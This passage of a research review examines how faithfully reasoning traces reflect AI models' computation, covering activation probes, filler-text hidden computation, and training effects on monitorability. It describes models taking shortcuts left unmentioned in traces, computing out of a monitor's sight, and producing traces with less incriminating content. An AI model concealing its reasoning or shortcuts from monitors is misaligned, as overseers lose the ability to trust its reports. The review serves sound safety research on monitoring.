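Evidence on how model size affects faithfulness is mixed. Du and colleagues cite Lanham and colleagues' results as evidence that traces may not be faithful, especially in larger models. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their steps more, independently of post-training. Both could be true. A larger model may need the trace less on an easy question, and so keep its answer when the trace is cut, but follow an altered step more consistently. Comparisons between models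 should therefore use the same type of edit on questions that are equally hard for each model.

The comparison that Liu and colleagues make in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, between a step's stated support and all the preceding text, can reveal undisclosed dependence without any editing. For an answer $y$ to a problem $q$, with supporting steps $\sigma$ and all steps $a$, the share of dependence beyond the stated support is

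$$\frac{\ln p(y\mid q,a)-\ln p(y\mid q,\sigma)}{\ln p(y\mid q,a)-\ln p(y\mid q)}$$

Suppose the model gives 147 a probability of 0.30 from the problem alone, 0.60 from the problem and its supporting steps, and 0.90 from the problem and the full trace. The share of the log-probability gain that comes from the rest of the trace is then $\ln 1.5/\ln 3$, or 37%. The full measure adds up the same quantities over all the steps.

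In mathematical and multi-step question answering, a higher share consistently came with greater uncertainty, but the share was only weakly or inconsistently related to correctness. A correct answer is therefore little evidence that the trace shows what the model relied on.

This measure would not detect the teacher's hint. All three probabilities are conditional on the prompt, so the hint's effect cancels out. If the hint alone made 147 almost certain, the top and bottom of the fraction would both be close to 0, and the result would be mostly noise.

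### Reading the answer from the activations

A probe is a classifier that can test whether a model's activations encode its final answer before that answer appears in the text. A researcher collects activations from many partial traces, trains the probe to predict each trace's final answer, and tests it on new traces. A reader or another language model tries to predict the same answers from the text so far. If the probe can predict the answer much earlier in the trace than the reader can, the activations contain information that isn't yet visible to the reader.

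In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana and colleagues found that a probe could find the final answer far earlier in the trace than a monitor could, according to the summary in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026). Boppana and colleagues call the text after that point performative, because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer.

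If a probe can find the answer, 147, in the model's activations after two sentences of both A and C, the later difference between subtraction and pairing may be only one of presentation. If the probe can't find the answer until after the last sum, the written calculation is more likely to have helped produce it.

Three controls make such a result easier to interpret. The first is to run a probe on only the activations at the end of the question. If it does equally well, the trace has added nothing that the probe can detect. The second is to make the model answer immediately at the same point. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) finds that, before a trace is complete, activations contain information about whether it will succeed. But He, Xiong and colleagues' test with forced answers showed that predicting success is different from already having the answer. The third control is to train the text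 reader on the same examples as the probe, since a trained probe has an unfair advantage over an untrained reader.

Even then, only an intervention on the activations can show that the model uses what the probe finds.

### Computation behind meaningless text

Baherwani and colleagues studied an extreme case in which the text is identical but the computation differs. They had 13 models answer immediately, without any reasoning, after seeing ten solved examples. In one version, filler text such as the numbers from 1 to 100 stood between each question and its answer. The filler was the same for every question, so it contained no information about any of them. A text comparison would find any two of these fillers identical, whatever the model computed while processing them.

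The tasks in the table were arithmetic with five to seven nested operations and multiplication of four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, with filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
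| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | 14.1% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

With 1,000 problems per task, the gains of 10 points or more are much too large to be due to chance. The study's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, deserves little weight. The researchers couldn't insert the filler into that model's response themselves, and they warn that its results may suffer from selection effects. If its reported margins are standard errors, like most others in the study, they also correspond to only about 410 usable answers without filler and 80 with it.

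In other experiments, researchers looked for the mechanism in Qwen3-235B on a task that involved counting variables in code. Lists of animals helped the model more than Fibonacci numbers did. When the researchers copied activations from the first 30 or so layers of the animal version into the Fibonacci version, they recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. They could also decode the correct answer more easily with a probe on the activations for the animal names. Copying activations gives stronger evidence than the probe because it changed the model's answers.

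Filler can help a model even when the model isn't working through the problem during it. In one multiplication test, the benefit remained when researchers prevented the model from drawing on the question during the filler, perhaps because the filler changed how the model distributed its attention. Some fillers also changed how a model behaved. When the filler was a list of words, Qwen3.5-397B abandoned the short answer format, and its multiplication accuracy fell to almost zero.

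The researchers also instructed models to withhold the product when it met a condition, such as being odd. Filler raised the share of odd products that Claude Opus 4.5 withheld from 33.5% to 44.5%, without lowering its accuracy on even products. The last digits of the factors are enough to tell whether a product is odd, since both factors must be odd, although the researchers describe this as computing a property of an answer that the model has not yet produced. The gains on two harder conditions were not significant for this model.

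The result still matters for comparing traces because some models perform better when they have more text to process, even if that text is meaningless. However, the gains are small compared with those from ordinary written reasoning, and neither of the two training methods tested produced a lasting benefit from filler.

### When training changes the trace more than the conduct

Comparing a model's traces from before and after training can mislead readers about how its behaviour has changed. For example, a developer who penalises a model for taking shortcuts might accidentally penalise its written reasoning as well.

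Before this training, the model takes 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks and mentions 90 of them in its traces. Afterwards it takes 56 and mentions 36, so the number it leaves unmentioned doubles from 10 to 20. The total falls by 44%, but a monitor that reads only the traces would report a 60% drop and miss the increase in unmentioned shortcuts.

Accidental training on traces may also have little effect. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines a case in which OpenAI graded traces by mistake during training. OpenAI concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability, and the reviewer thought the evidence removed 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

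Traces can also become less informative even when nobody grades them. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes one such loss to rewards that don't match what the developers want. It also notes that training on final outputs may affect the traces because the same model writes both.

Training can also make traces more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, rewarded traces that were informative about the model's own output. This improved monitorability in all three models whose traces earlier training had made less informative. But a trace can predict the output perfectly without showing how the model reached it, for example by always stating the answer in the first line.

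OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, studies two indirect signs of monitorability. One is how well a model performs without a trace, which improves with some changes in architecture and with lower perplexity (better prediction of ordinary text). The other is controllability, or how well a model follows instructions about its own trace, which can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. The researchers call both measures imperfect but conclude that traces will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

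An earlier OpenAI study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, was more reassuring about controllability. It tested 13 models with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters, and the frontier models followed between 0.1% and 15.4% of these instructions. In one small open model, reinforcement learning on mathematics reduced controllability more than tenfold, but the newer result shows that not all such training has this effect. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports on the UK AI Security Institute's tests of frontier models, which found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than expected.

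### Are traces more reliable when the model needs them?

Many of the cases above involve tasks that a model can do without writing out any reasoning. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that if a model needs a written trace to complete a task, the relevant reasoning has to appear in the text, where a monitor can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes traces as a useful but possibly fragile source of information about a model's intentions.

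Some later evidence supports this argument. Du and colleagues found at least one consequential step in almost all responses to the hard AIME problems, but in fewer of the responses to easier problems. The small gains from filler suggest that hidden computation is a poor substitute for written reasoning on tasks that need many steps. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that longer reasoning tends to make models easier to monitor.

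The main difficulty is that fewer and fewer tasks require a trace. On Baherwani and colleagues' arithmetic problems, GPT-5.2 got 23.2% right without a trace or filler, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8%. The first model could therefore need a trace for a problem that the second can solve without one. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity are also better at working without traces. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's report on its Astra model, whose traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

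A trace can also be necessary without being complete. Suppose a teacher's hint suggests 126 instead of 147, and the model adds 21 to its list of multiples to reach that number. The model may need every written calculation, so deleting the 84 would change the answer, but the trace would still omit why 21 is in the list. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* argues for several levels of necessity instead of a yes-or-no distinction, and for testing each type of monitorability separately.

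The argument from necessity is therefore stronger for process than for influence. If a model can't find 147 without writing down the sums, the trace probably contains much of the calculation, but it may not show what led the model to choose it. Researchers can test necessity by comparing accuracy on the same questions with and without a trace. They have to repeat this test for each new model, and they still need a cue experiment to find out why the model gave its answer.
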